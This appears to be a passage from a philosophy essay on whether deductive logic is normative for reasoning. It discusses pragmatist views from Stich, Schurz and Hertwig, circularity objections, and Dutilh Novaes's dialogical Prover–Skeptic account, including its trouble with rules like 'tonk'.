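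Stich thinks that we should judge ways of reasoning by whether they get us things we value. Gerhard Schurz and Ralph Hertwig take a similar view in *Cognitive success* and object to standards that rest on intuition alone. On this account logic is a tool, and its origin matters no more than the wheel's. A person who has never learned formal reasoning has a reason to learn it if it would serve their purposes, and otherwise has none.

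In an earlier paper, *Cognitive success*, Schurz argues that general systems of logic can pass this test, but only together with successful inductive reasoning. The villager's case shows why logic needs induction. A valid rule leads from true premises to true conclusions, but it doesn't help anyone choose the premises. A man who drew every conclusion that followed from what strangers told him would form false beliefs whenever they told him something false. He would do better to learn first which strangers to trust.

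The main difficulty is that the benefits of consistency are uncertain. Anna, who thought a man more likely to be a Republican lawyer than a lawyer, loses money only if somebody notices and offers her the right bets. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig find little evidence that this sort of inconsistency leaves people worse off, or that they would fail to learn if it did. Judging logic by its results is also circular, because we have to reason to compare the results of two tools. Boghossian makes this objection to W. V. Quine's idea that experience could justify logic, since anyone who weighs the evidence will use modus ponens to do it.

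Dutilh Novaes (2015), in *A dialogical, multi-agent account of the normativity of logic*, argues that philosophers have struggled with bridge principles because they applied the norms of deductive logic to an individual's thinking. In her view, those norms apply to special kinds of debate between people, such as the exchanges she describes between a Prover and a Skeptic.

Most of Harman's difficulties disappear if she is right. A debater has to concede only the conclusions her opponent puts to her, so she needn't fill her mind with trivial ones. She needn't concede a remote conclusion until her opponent has led her to it in steps she can follow. And granting a premise in a debate doesn't commit her to believing it, so she is free to change her mind afterwards.

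On this account, a person who has never joined such a debate doesn't break its rules by declining to answer from the premises, just as someone who has never played chess doesn't break its rules by leaving the board alone. The history of logic can't undermine the authority of these rules, because they wouldn't exist without that history. The account suits belief-bracketing very well, since people agree to do it together.

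It suits the rules of inference less well. Stovall notes that her later book doesn't settle whether deduction is justified or whether it is a norm for thinking. Debaters can agree on who speaks first and which premises to grant, but agreeing to allow an inference doesn't guarantee that it leads from true premises to a true conclusion. If a community adopted "tonk", each side could prove anything from the first premise the other granted, so proofs would not help its members find out what is true.
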